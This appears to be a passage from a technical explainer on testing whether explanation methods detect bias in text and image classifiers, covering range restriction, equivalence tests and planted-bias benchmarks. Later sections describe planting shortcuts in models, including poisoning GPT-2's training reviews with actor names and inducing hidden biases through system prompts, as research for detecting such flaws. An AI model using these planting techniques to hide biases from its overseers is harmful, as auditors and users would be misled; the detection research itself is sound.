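The last step is to estimate how much of the drop comes from the narrower range alone. The tester recalculates the original classifier's correlation using the retrained classifier's spread of unfairness, with the noise unchanged. If the observed correlation is close to this prediction, there is no sign that the explanation got worse. A much lower correlation means something else changed too, such as the slope, the scatter or the reliability of the unfairness measure.

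Putting the retrained classifier's own slope and scatter into the formula would test nothing, because the formula would then reproduce the observed correlation by arithmetic.

A tester who doubts the formula's assumptions can instead draw a sample of the original classifier's predictions in which unfairness has the same distribution as in the retrained classifier, then compute the correlation in that sample. The tester should use one word list to choose the predictions and another to compute the correlation. Otherwise the sample will over-represent comments whose unfairness looks low only because of measurement error.

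### The CDA models

These steps are relevant to Wang and colleagues' view that low correlations after CDA are not serious evidence against explanation methods. The table gives their results for BERT on Civil Comments, in percent or percentage points.

| | Race, default | Race, CDA | Gender, default | Gender, CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.38 | 76.83 | 88.05 | 86.70 |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.17 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
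| Disparity in false positives | 0.50 | 5.88 | 0.03 | 2.00 |
| Disparity in false negatives | 10.04 | 18.45 | 11.98 | 7.57 |

For race, CDA reduced average individual unfairness to 16% of its original level. If the spread of individual unfairness fell in proportion and the noise stayed the same, the correlation for absolute occlusion would drop from 0.66 to about 0.14 with no decline in explanation quality. The study's tables give averages but not spreads, so the proportional fall is an assumption, and other assumptions give very different predictions.

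| Spread of unfairness | Noise in the scores | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 16% | Unchanged | 0.14 |
| Falls to 16% | Halved | 0.27 |
| Falls to 16% | Falls to 16% | 0.66 |
| Halved | Unchanged | 0.40 |

An observed correlation of 0.14 would be harmless if the spread fell to 16% of its original value and the noise stayed the same, but it would show a real loss if the spread only halved.

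### The case for the lenient reading

Wang and colleagues' argument also has a parallel in education. Judging an explanation method by its correlation on a debiased model is like judging an entrance exam by how well it ranks the students it admitted. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called judging exams this way a "time-honoured fallacy". The admitted students had similar exam results, so the correlation is low even if the exam was good at selecting students.

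CDA also makes a low correlation likely for occlusion. CDA trains a classifier to treat "black" and "white" alike, but not to ignore them, so the two words' effects may rise and fall together. In that case, as explained earlier, even a perfectly accurate occlusion score correlates only weakly with the effect of swapping the words.

Retraining alone does not seem to stop explanation methods from working. Two other debiasing methods left BERT's average unfairness for race at 3.79 and 3.83 points, and the best explanation methods still worked well on those models.

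Wang and colleagues also trained BERT models with a penalty on the attribution scores of group terms. The correlations for occlusion and most L2 scores changed little or even improved, although such a penalty might be expected to hide bias from explanations. Judging by the study's figures, two of these models were still biased, with average unfairness of about 1.5 and 2.8 points, compared with 3.6 for the default model in that experiment.

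### The case against it

Correlations can be high even when average unfairness is low. Default BERT averaged 0.66 points for gender, and the best explanation methods generally had high correlations there. The same two debiasing methods lowered the gender average to 0.42 and 0.48 points, below the CDA model's 0.50 for race. Wang and colleagues include both of these gender models in their main results on successful detection. The correlations may be higher for gender because the bias is concentrated in a few comments or because the reliance scores are less noisy. Either way, an average of 0.50 points does not by itself explain a low correlation.

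The models trained with the attribution penalty are a similar reason for doubt. In the model with 1.5 points, the correlation for absolute occlusion would have dropped from 0.66 to about 0.34 if the spread had fallen in proportion to the average and the noise had stayed the same. But Wang and colleagues describe occlusion as at most marginally affected by this kind of training. Apparently the spread fell proportionally less than the average, or the noise fell too, and the same could be true of CDA.

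The gender results provide a check, because CDA reduced average unfairness for gender by only a quarter. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.66 would fall to about 0.55. A much larger drop would need another explanation.

Some explanations got worse in the models trained with the penalty. Correlations for attention fell substantially, especially when the penalty used attention. Correlations for occlusion held up on the same predictions and unfairness values, so a narrower range of unfairness cannot account for the difference. Testers can make this comparison for any retrained model by using the formula to calculate the expected drop for each method. If one method's correlation falls much further than expected while the others match the formula, the problem is probably in that method.

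It is also unclear how much bias CDA removed, because CDA trains on swapped group terms and individual unfairness measures the response to the same kind of swap. A low unfairness score shows that the training worked on that test, but the classifier may still treat groups differently when a comment uses other words for them. A tester can check this by measuring unfairness again with group terms that were left out of the augmentation. If unfairness is much higher for those terms, the original measure missed some of the bias, and a low correlation with it is weak evidence about the explanation.

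The error rates also point to remaining differences between groups. After CDA, the racial disparity rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points in false positives and from 10.04 to 18.45 in false negatives. Across the two datasets and four ways of training BERT and RoBERTa, CDA increased the racial disparity in false positives in all eight comparisons and in false negatives in seven, though the comparisons on each dataset use the same test comments and so aren't independent. Perhaps the default models' reactions to group terms had offset other differences between the comments, such as topic or dialect. Whatever the cause, a classifier with an 18-point gap in missed toxic comments is still biased in at least one sense that matters to its users.

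### What the CDA result is evidence for

Wang and colleagues argue that detection matters less when fewer predictions are biased. This is reasonable for the bias that swaps reveal, but the larger disparities in error rates are a reason to examine the model more closely.

The evidence supports the claim that a low correlation after CDA does not count much against an explanation method. It does not count in the method's favour either, because good and useless methods can both show a low correlation when little unfairness remains. Without the spread, slope and reliability, the result is neutral.

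More precise figures could change that. If the spread did fall to 16%, the noise stayed the same and each cell held about 1,000 predictions, a working explanation should average about 0.14 and a useless one about 0.025. The average of four cells would have a standard error of about 0.02, small enough to distinguish the two. A result near 0.14 would be modest evidence for the method, and one near 0.03 would be evidence against it.

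### What a claim of absent bias requires

A classifier may be unfair even if a test finds no significant unfairness, because almost any bias can be non-significant when the sample is small enough. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks 8% of harmless comments about one group as toxic and 5% of those about another, with 200 comments in each group. The difference of 3 points is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 8 points, so the true difference could be well above 3 points.

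To claim that bias is absent, a team needs an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference it is willing to treat as negligible. The team should set the margin before seeing the results, based on the harm that a difference of that size would do. It then has to show that the true difference is probably smaller. For a 2-point margin on the difference in false positive rates, the usual test at the 5% level requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −2 and 2. If both groups had a true rate of 6.5%, the team would need about 2,600 harmless comments per group for an 80% chance of passing. The CDA model's disparity of 5.88 would fail the test at any smaller margin, whatever the sample size.

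Individual unfairness cannot be negative, so only an upper bound matters. Both the average and the rate of serious cases need one. One useful measure is the share of *flips*, cases where the swap changes the decision.

A model can be biased even if a test finds no flips. If the true flip rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ of about $3/n$, so the rate could still be as high as about 0.3% after 1,000 trials with no flips. On a site that classifies a million such comments a day, that rate would produce about 3,000 flips daily. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a flip. If only 100 of the 1,000 comments mention Muslims, the bound for those comments is about 3%.

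The claim should also state the model's accuracy, because a classifier that gives every comment the same score has no individual unfairness. When Wang and colleagues combined a penalty on input × gradient scores with other debiasing methods, some models reached an average unfairness for race of 0.000 to 0.012 points. These results may be excellent, but the comparison reports no accuracy for the combined models, so they may instead have stopped distinguishing between comments.

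### Overcorrection in research on hiring

Range restriction is an attractive defence because researchers can use it to excuse almost any low correlation. Personnel psychologists have argued for years about how much to correct for it. They study how well a test predicts job performance, but usually have performance ratings only for people who got the job. Those people's test scores vary less than those of all applicants, so researchers correct the correlation upwards.

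Corrections for range restriction and measurement error can raise a correlation substantially. Richardson and Norgate (2015), in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, describe hundreds of early studies that found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3 between intelligence tests and job performance, which these corrections roughly doubled to 0.5. They object that the corrections rest on many assumptions that the original reports rarely state.

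In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that the field had systematically overcorrected. The correction requires knowing how widely scores varied among applicants. Few studies report this, so researchers applied the figure from those that did to all of them. The studies that reported it had mostly tested applicants, sometimes using the test itself to decide whom to hire. But in about 80% of studies, researchers tested current employees, who had been hired on some other basis.

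The size of the correction depends heavily on how the employer selected applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculate that hiring the top half of applicants on the test itself reduces the standard deviation of their scores to 0.60 of its original value, which requires a 67% correction. If the employer used something else that correlates at 0.50 or less with the test, the standard deviation usually stays above 0.90 of its original value, and the correction should be under about 10%.

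Their revised estimates for some methods are much lower than the standard figures from 1998, as a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), shows. Ability tests fell from 0.51 to 0.31, work samples from 0.54 to 0.33 and structured interviews from 0.51 to 0.42, although some of the changes reflect newer data as well as the corrections. The follow-up recommends a "principle of conservative estimation", which means correcting only when there is a sound basis for estimating how much the range shrank.

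Critics replied that missing information about range restriction does not mean that no restriction occurred. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues answered that they support corrections when researchers have the information to make them. The dispute is still open. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education* cites one side as suggesting increases of 0 to 30%, and the other as suggesting 30% to over 70% under typical admissions conditions.

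### Avoiding the same mistake in fairness tests

The reference is the easiest thing to get wrong. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) attribute some of the overcorrection for ability tests to researchers using national norms instead of the spread of scores among recent local applicants. In a fairness test, the right reference is the classifier before retraining, tested on the same comments with the same swaps. A tester who instead compared the retrained classifier with a notoriously biased one could explain away any low correlation.

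Applying more than one correction is also risky. Range restriction lowers a measure's reliability as well as its correlations, and *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* warns that correcting with a reliability from a restricted sample can overstate the result. If a tester divides the original classifier's correlation by the reliability measured on the retrained one, the corrected correlation will be too high.

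A correction also magnifies sampling error. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.03 in a cell of 1,000 predictions, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.09. If the spread in that cell is 16% of the original, correcting for the reduction widens the interval to about −0.20 to 0.51, which is compatible with both a useless explanation and a good one.

An employer will use the test on the full range of applicants, so in hiring the corrected correlation describes a real use. But nobody plans to deploy the more biased version of a debiased classifier, so for classifiers the correction only helps a tester judge whether the explanation method still works.

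### When to make no correction

Li and Ni give a rule for when not to correct a correlation. Their method deals with measurement noise, not range restriction, but the danger is similar. The standard correction, which reverses Spearman's formula, produces huge values when an estimated reliability is close to zero. They tried it on two image-difficulty scores, calculated separately for 100 image classes. For 70 classes, it gave impossible correlations above 1 in magnitude, the largest about 24,000.

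They prove that the standard correction has an infinite average squared error even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs. Trimming impossible values back to 1 does not help much. In simulations with 50 examples, a reliability of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4, the trimmed correction had an average squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for no correction.

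Li and Ni's method first tests whether each reliability is distinguishable from zero. If either is not, the method returns the uncorrected correlation and labels it as such. If both are, it divides by upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities rather than the estimates, which makes the correction smaller and keeps the result between −1 and 1.

For example, suppose a heavily debiased classifier has a true spread of unfairness of only 0.3 points, and each of two word lists has an error of 1 point. MSB is then about 1.18 and MSW is 1, which gives a reliability of 0.15. With 100 comments, the ratio of MSB to MSW must exceed about 1.29 to pass at the 10% level that Li and Ni recommend, so the measure fails and the method would not correct the correlation. With 1,000 comments, the cut-off is about 1.08 and the measure passes. If the reliance scores had no noise of this kind, the method would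 then correct an observed correlation of 0.10 to 0.21, compared with 0.26 under the standard correction.

In Li and Ni's simulations with low reliability and at most 50 examples, the method made no correction in 84% to 94% of runs. With 500 examples it usually made one, and it reduced the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. The guarantees for its confidence bounds assume that values and noise are normally distributed. Individual unfairness doesn't meet this assumption because it is an absolute value with many results near zero. A fairness tester should therefore treat the cut-off as approximate and check it by resampling comments.

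Corrections are least useful for ranking explanation methods. In simulations, Provenzano found that the uncorrected method ordered 82% of pairs of candidate metrics correctly, compared with 64% for the most aggressive correction, even though every correction was given the exact size of the shared error. If several explanation methods are tested on the same predictions, the unfairness measure has the same reliability for all of them, so correcting for that reliability cannot change their order.

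### What each pattern allows a tester to conclude

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Upper bounds on average unfairness, serious cases and flips are all below margins set in advance, including for words not used in training | The bias that these swaps can reveal is negligible; the explanation method remains untested |
| Individual unfairness is low, but error rates differ between groups by more than the margin | Swapping group terms has little effect, but the classifier still treats the groups unequally |
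| Unfairness is low for words used in training and higher for other words | Some bias remains that the original measure misses; repeat the test with the other words |
| Unfairness varies less than before, the slope and scatter are similar, and the correlation matches the prediction | The explanation is about as good as before, but may be little help in finding the bias that remains |
| Unfairness varies as much as before and the measure is reliable, but the correlation is much lower | The scores track unfairness less well on this classifier |
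| One method falls well below its prediction while others match theirs on the same comments | That method probably got worse; range restriction does not explain the drop |
| The correlation is low, but the highest scores catch most serious cases | The method is useful for flagging those cases |
| The measure's reliability is indistinguishable from zero | Cannot tell; even a perfect explanation could have a low correlation |
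| The interval for the slope includes both zero and the original slope | Cannot tell whether the explanation works |
| Only average unfairness and the correlation are known | Cannot tell |

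## Testing explanation methods on models whose bias is known

Testers never know for certain how biased an ordinary classifier is, so a low correlation can remain ambiguous even after careful statistical analysis. Researchers can avoid this problem by training one model to depend on a chosen feature and another to ignore it, then running the same explanation method on both. A sound method gives the feature high scores in the first model and low scores in the second.

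To investigate why the toxicity classifier's correlation fell to 0.18 after retraining, the tester could train two more copies, one in which "Muslim" strongly raises the predicted toxicity and one in which it has no effect. If the explanation method gives "Muslim" high scores only in the biased copy, the low correlation probably means that the retrained classifier has little bias left. Low scores in both copies would mean that the method misses bias, and high scores in both would mean that its high scores are not evidence of bias.

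### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set out the fullest version of this design in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image classifiers. The classifiers judged a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis from a knee X-ray or recognised ten breeds of dog. To plant a bias, the researchers added a signal (a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. If every X-ray of a child before puberty carries the tag, a network can learn to look for the tag instead of the bones.

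Adebayo and colleagues then checked that the network had learned to associate the signal with its class. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model assigned to another class, added the signal, and measured the share that switched to the signal's class, which they called the *spurious score*. They counted a model as biased if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

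Four gradient-based methods produced the explanations, which were heatmaps of how much each pixel contributed to the model's output. The study compared the heatmaps using SSIM, an index of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. It treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Measure | What it compares | Good result |
|---|---|---|
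| Known signal (K-SSD) | The biased model's heatmap for an image with the signal, and an ideal heatmap that highlights only the signal | High |
| Cause for concern (CCM) | The two models' heatmaps for an image without the signal | Low |
| False alarm (FAM) | The two models' heatmaps for an image with the signal | Low |
| False alarm against the ideal (FAM-GT) | The clean model's heatmap for an image with the signal, and the ideal heatmap | Low |

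The cause-for-concern measure represents an auditor who does not know what the signal is and so has no reason to examine images that contain it. This auditor can notice a problem only if the biased model's heatmaps look unusual on ordinary images.

### High scores on clean models

The tag results show why a test needs a clean model. The table lists similarity to the ideal heatmap, first for the biased model (K-SSD) and then for the clean model (FAM-GT).

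| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it moves backwards through the network. Guided Backpropagation does very well on the biased models, but its heatmaps for clean models also resemble the ideal one. Averaged over all twelve comparisons, the heatmaps score 0.68 for the biased models and 0.60 for the clean models. For dogs, the plain gradient highlights the tag slightly more in the model that does not use it.

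An unbiased text classifier could still rely on the word "Muslim" to some extent. An average reliance score of 0.10 for that word therefore means little until the tester knows the word's score from an unbiased classifier on the same comments. If that score is 0.09, almost none of the 0.10 is evidence of bias.

Some of these false alarms may be real reactions to the tag. The spurious score counts only changed decisions, so a tag could raise the probability of its class in every image and still leave the score at zero, as long as another class remained more probable. A tester working with text should therefore check that a model is clean by measuring individual unfairness, which also captures changes too small to alter a decision.

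Blur was much harder to find. On biased models, similarity to the ideal heatmap was only 0.13 to 0.35, even though the comparison assumes that the auditor knows about the blur.

The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. In the tag test, three of the methods scored 0.32 to 0.42, so the biased and clean models' heatmaps differed considerably on ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. They may be right, because heatmaps can differ without suggesting what is wrong. But the heatmaps of two clean models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, and the scores can't be interpreted without that comparison.

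### What 200 users made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores for named concepts (a method called TCAV), the most influential training images, or just the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

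| Shown to participants | Clean model, no warning | Biased model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Biased model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who received both a warning and TCAV rejected the biased model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when users do not know what to look for.

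That is a fair conclusion for someone deciding whether to deploy a model, since a rating of 3 would not prevent deployment. But the explanations did have some effect. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the biased model's median rating by a point and left the clean model's unchanged. Influential images lowered both medians, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. A study without a clean model would not have shown this difference between the methods.

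### Information that people may not see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion by replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted signal (a square, a stripe or noise), they trained 100 biased and 100 clean models to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the model was biased. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models, where guessing would score 0.5.

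The table gives the scores for Integrated Gradients heatmaps on two datasets. "Unrelated images" lack the signal and belong to classes that the signal does not mark.

| Signal | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

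The classifier identified biased models almost perfectly on 3dshapes, even from heatmaps in which Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing that would alert a person. Other kinds of explanation scored lower on that dataset but still above 0.5.

They also criticise the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues. In a test with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, where ideal heatmaps score 1.000. But Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity below 0.001 for two random images. SSIM depends on how the software scales the images, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, an SSIM value can't be interpreted without a baseline from the same software.

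The two studies are compatible because participants in the user study had to notice an unfamiliar problem, while Cardozo and colleagues' classifier had learned from thousands of labelled explanations how one planted signal changes a heatmap. The signal was therefore "unknown" only in that nobody described it to the classifier. An auditor with a single model to check has no such training set. To build one, the auditor would have to choose a bias to plant, and an auditor who has a specific bias in mind can usually test for it directly with swaps.

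The perfect scores on unrelated images also make it less clear what the classifier detected. Training on altered images may change a network in many ways, and the classifier could have recognised those changes rather than reliance on the signal. To check this, researchers could train a third set of models on images in which the signal appears equally often in every class. These models would be exposed to the signal, but using it would not help them predict the class. If the classifier labelled them as biased, its accuracy would be weak evidence that it detects bias.

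### Planted shortcuts in text

Researchers who plant a bias in text must also show that the model uses it. A model may ignore a feature that predicts the label perfectly if the rest of the text predicts the label just as well. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) solves this by reassigning the labels at random before adding the feature. Nothing else in the data then predicts the label, so a model with high accuracy must use the feature. In the paper's image experiments, SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered region. But that region covered 40% of the image, so random scores would have placed 40% there.

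Bastings and colleagues, who used artificial tokens to show the advantage of gradient magnitudes on BERT, checked their models differently, by testing each one on texts in which only the shortcut determined the label. Models trained with the shortcut labeled almost 100% of these texts correctly, compared with 50% for models trained without it. The shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.6 points, so someone who looked only at the usual test results would not have noticed it.

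The tests used three kinds of shortcut. In the first, one token decides the label. In the second, that token counts only if another particular token is present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides the label. The table shows the share of shortcut tokens that BERT's explanations ranked at the top for toxic comments.

| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
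| Gradient, L2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| LIME, 100 altered copies | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Input × gradient | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

LIME masks random words in many copies of a text and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. With 3,000 copies, it identified the easiest shortcut perfectly but found little more than half of the tokens when context mattered. Its weaker results with 100 copies support the suspicion that Kernel SHAP, which also relies on altered copies, did badly in the hate speech study because it used too few.

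The Integrated Gradients row is for one configuration, which explains the model's raw output score. Explaining the probability instead lowered the method's result for a single token from 0.69 to between 0.27 and 0.28. A method can therefore do badly on a planted test because of a setting that the tester could easily change.

These results do not measure false alarms, because Bastings and colleagues used clean models only to verify the shortcuts. A false alarm test would also examine the clean models' explanations. Rankings are poorly suited to such a test because some word always ranks first, even if no word matters.

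*Explanation Bias is a Product* shows that the word an explanation ranks first can be misleading. The study trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer version, on meaningless strings with random labels, so neither model had anything to learn. An unbiased method would have ranked each of the 20 positions first about equally often. On strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient's distance from this even spread was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, on a scale from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients was much closer, at 0.11 and 0.16. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the usual measures of faithfulness, were near zero for every method and so did not expose the problem. A tester should therefore vary where the group term appears.

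More recent work plants shortcuts in models that generate text. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to judge film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. They compared the explanation scores for a shortcut name with those for a random name in the same review. This comparison needs no second model and corrects for any general tendency of the explanation method to score names highly. It does not show how the shortcut name would score in a model trained without the shortcut, so a thorough test would include both comparisons.

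LIME separated the two kinds of names about as well as the researchers' own method, which traces the output back through the attention components that push it towards a label. Both did better than Integrated Gradients. The new method left a wider gap between the typical scores for the two kinds, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off, and it needs only one run of the model, while LIME used 3,000. Disabling the attention components it identified reduced the accuracy lost to misleading names from 30 points to 6, which is good evidence that the model was using them.

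Retraining a large language model to give it a bias can take a lot of compute. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) instead adds the bias through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Its 80 test cases cover an open and a hidden bias in each direction for 20 concepts, such as gender and ethnicity. But the bias then comes from words in the input, so an attribution method could correctly give most of the credit to the instruction and little to the group term. A tester might wrongly record that as a miss.

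### Sentences that differ only in gender

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) builds a test around real gender words. It takes 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and writes each in a female, a male and a non-binary version, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle" in the male version. The model has to identify the version. The versions are otherwise identical, so a model that ignored the gender words would give the same answer to all three and be right a third of the time. A second, harder dataset changes only the words that refer to the subject of the sentence, so "Aunt" stays the same in every version.

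The measure is *mass accuracy*, the share of the total attribution that falls on the changed words. If the first two words of a four-word sentence were changed and the four scores are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1, mass accuracy is 0.9. Mass accuracy does not penalize a method for highlighting only one of the changed words, since the model may need only one.

Wilming and colleagues retrained different parts of BERT. They also trained a small network with one attention layer on these sentences alone, so it could not have learned gender stereotypes from other text. The retrained BERT models reached 98.7% to 99.8% accuracy on the easier dataset. On the harder dataset, most explanation methods gave less than a quarter of their attribution to the changed words. Integrated Gradients did best on BERT. Explanation methods scored much higher on the small network, and retraining BERT's embeddings also improved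 their scores.

Wilming and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to gender bias left over from BERT's original training. That is plausible, but the small network is also far simpler than BERT, and attribution methods may work better on simple networks regardless of how they were trained. Testing the methods on a full-sized BERT trained from scratch on gender-balanced text would distinguish between the two explanations.

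In one example, input × gradient gave high importance to the name "Bella" for a fully retrained BERT. The name appears in all three versions of the sentence, so it cannot help the model tell them apart. Either BERT still associates the name with women, or the importance score is wrong. Replacing "Bella" with another name and rerunning the model would show which.

GECOBench also covers only models that are supposed to use gender words, so it tests whether an explanation method finds those words when they matter. A fairness auditor needs to know, too, whether the method highlights them when they don't matter. A tester could check this by training the same networks to predict something unrelated to gender from the same sentences. The scores for gender words should then fall to about the level of other words.

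### Several strengths of planted bias

A method that detects a strong planted bias may still miss weaker ones. To find the weakest bias it can detect, researchers plant biases of several strengths and plot the method's scores against strength.

Eshuijs and colleagues varied how often the actors' names appeared in the training reviews and how consistently they matched the label. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the reviews, inserting the misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. At 1%, the model misclassified every review with the misleading name. At 0.1%, with names that matched the label only 80% of the time, accuracy dropped by 4 points. The effect is not proportional to the amount of altered data, so a tester should plot explanation scores against the measured effect on the output.

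Two image studies report such curves. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured patch to some of the dog pictures in a training set, varying the share from 0% to 100% in 17 steps, and found that its explanations pointed to the patch more as the share rose. *Hide and Seek* (2026) used four levels and examined the scores of genuine features, which should fall as the model comes to depend on the shortcut. The average of these scores correlated with the model's accuracy when the shortcut was unavailable, at 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on the other.

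But a high correlation across levels is not enough. In the invented example below, a team relabels some harmless comments about Muslims as toxic, trains classifiers on the resulting data and applies three explanation methods. All figures outside the first column are averages in percentage points.

| Harmless comments relabelled | Individual unfairness | Reliance, method A | Reliance, method B | Reliance, method C |
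|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 5% | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 20% | 12 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| 40% | 25 | 24 | 11 | 12 |

Across the five levels of bias, the correlation between explanation scores and unfairness is above 0.99 for method A, 0.99 for B and 0.93 for C. Yet B gives "Muslim" a substantial score even in an unbiased classifier, and C's scores barely change until the bias is severe.

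To compare the methods, suppose that each one's average score has a standard deviation of 1 point when the team retrains the same classifier. The team could set each method's alarm level two standard deviations above its clean average, at 3 for A and C and 8 for B. The average score first exceeds that level when unfairness reaches 5 points for A, 12 for B and 25 for C.

A tester can use these limits to judge how much bias a negative result rules out. If method A gives a new classifier of the same type a score of 1, unfairness from the group term is probably below about 5 points. The same score from method C would rule out only a very strong bias, so a tester who ran only C might mistake the score for evidence of fairness.

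Setting the alarm level requires enough clean models. If five clean models produce no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 45%. With 100, the upper limit is about 3%. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models for each condition, and Cardozo and colleagues trained 100.

The number of test examples matters too. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which studies classifiers trained on a model's internal states, varies both the signal strength and the number of examples (100, 300 or 1,000) and repeats each combination eight times. It also runs the procedure on pure noise to measure how often the procedure reports bias that is not there. Someone testing attribution scores could run the same check with a clean model and randomly chosen "group terms".

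### Does planted bias resemble learned bias?

Most planted biases are easier to find than bias learned from ordinary data. A planted shortcut is often a single token that determines the label. Ordinary bias may depend on context, spread over many words, or be mixed with information that the model should use. The LIME results show that performance can drop quickly when a shortcut involves two tokens, and the blur results suggest that diffuse bias, such as bias against a dialect, may also be hard to find.

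These tests also trade realism for certainty. Randomizing the labels proves that a model uses the planted feature because it removes every other reason for the model's predictions, but a real toxicity classifier combines a group term with insults, topic and tone. Fully synthetic tests give up more realism for more certainty. *AttributionLab* (2023) acknowledges that its synthetic settings may look primitive compared with real data, but defends them as a laboratory for examining methods before deployment.

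Bias can also depend on the absence of a word. If a classifier treats comments more leniently when they mention no group, the missing term has no token to receive a score. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar weakness when attributing GPT-2's sentiment judgements to features inside the network. For pairs of sentences with a known difference, attribution located added sentiment with an AUC of 0.79, but its AUC for removed sentiment was 0.52, barely better than chance.

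One result suggests that a method that finds planted shortcuts can also find those a model learns from ordinary data. Film reviews often contain ratings such as "4/10", which sentiment models learn to rely on. When Eshuijs and colleagues applied their method to unaltered reviews, it was better at finding this shortcut than LIME or Integrated Gradients. But a rating is nearly as simple as a planted token, so this result is weak evidence that the method would find subtler bias.

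Failure to detect a planted bias is therefore stronger evidence than success. A method that misses a strong, simple planted bias under reasonable settings is unlikely to find a weaker, more scattered one. Success on the simple case shows only that the method can work.

A more realistic test would use a pair of models with naturally learned bias, such as Wang and colleagues' BERT classifiers before and after CDA. CDA greatly reduced individual unfairness for race, so the second model should have lower reliance scores on the same comments. This comparison is less controlled than one with planted bias, because retraining changes other things too and the bias has to be estimated from the swaps. But if a method easily distinguishes models with planted bias and gives this pair the same scores, the planted bias was probably too easy to find.

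## Comparing models by their explanation scores

Deploying the classifier with the lowest average reliance score can be a mistake, even if the explanation method finds every candidate's biased predictions almost perfectly. The size of the scores affects a comparison of averages but not the fairness correlation.

### Two good correlations and the wrong choice

In the invented example below, two classifiers process the same five comments. All figures are in percentage points.

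| Comment | Classifier P: unfairness | P: reliance | Classifier Q: unfairness | Q: reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.1 | 3 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.9 | 4 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5 | 15.0 |
| Average | 6 | 3.0 | 3 | 9.0 |

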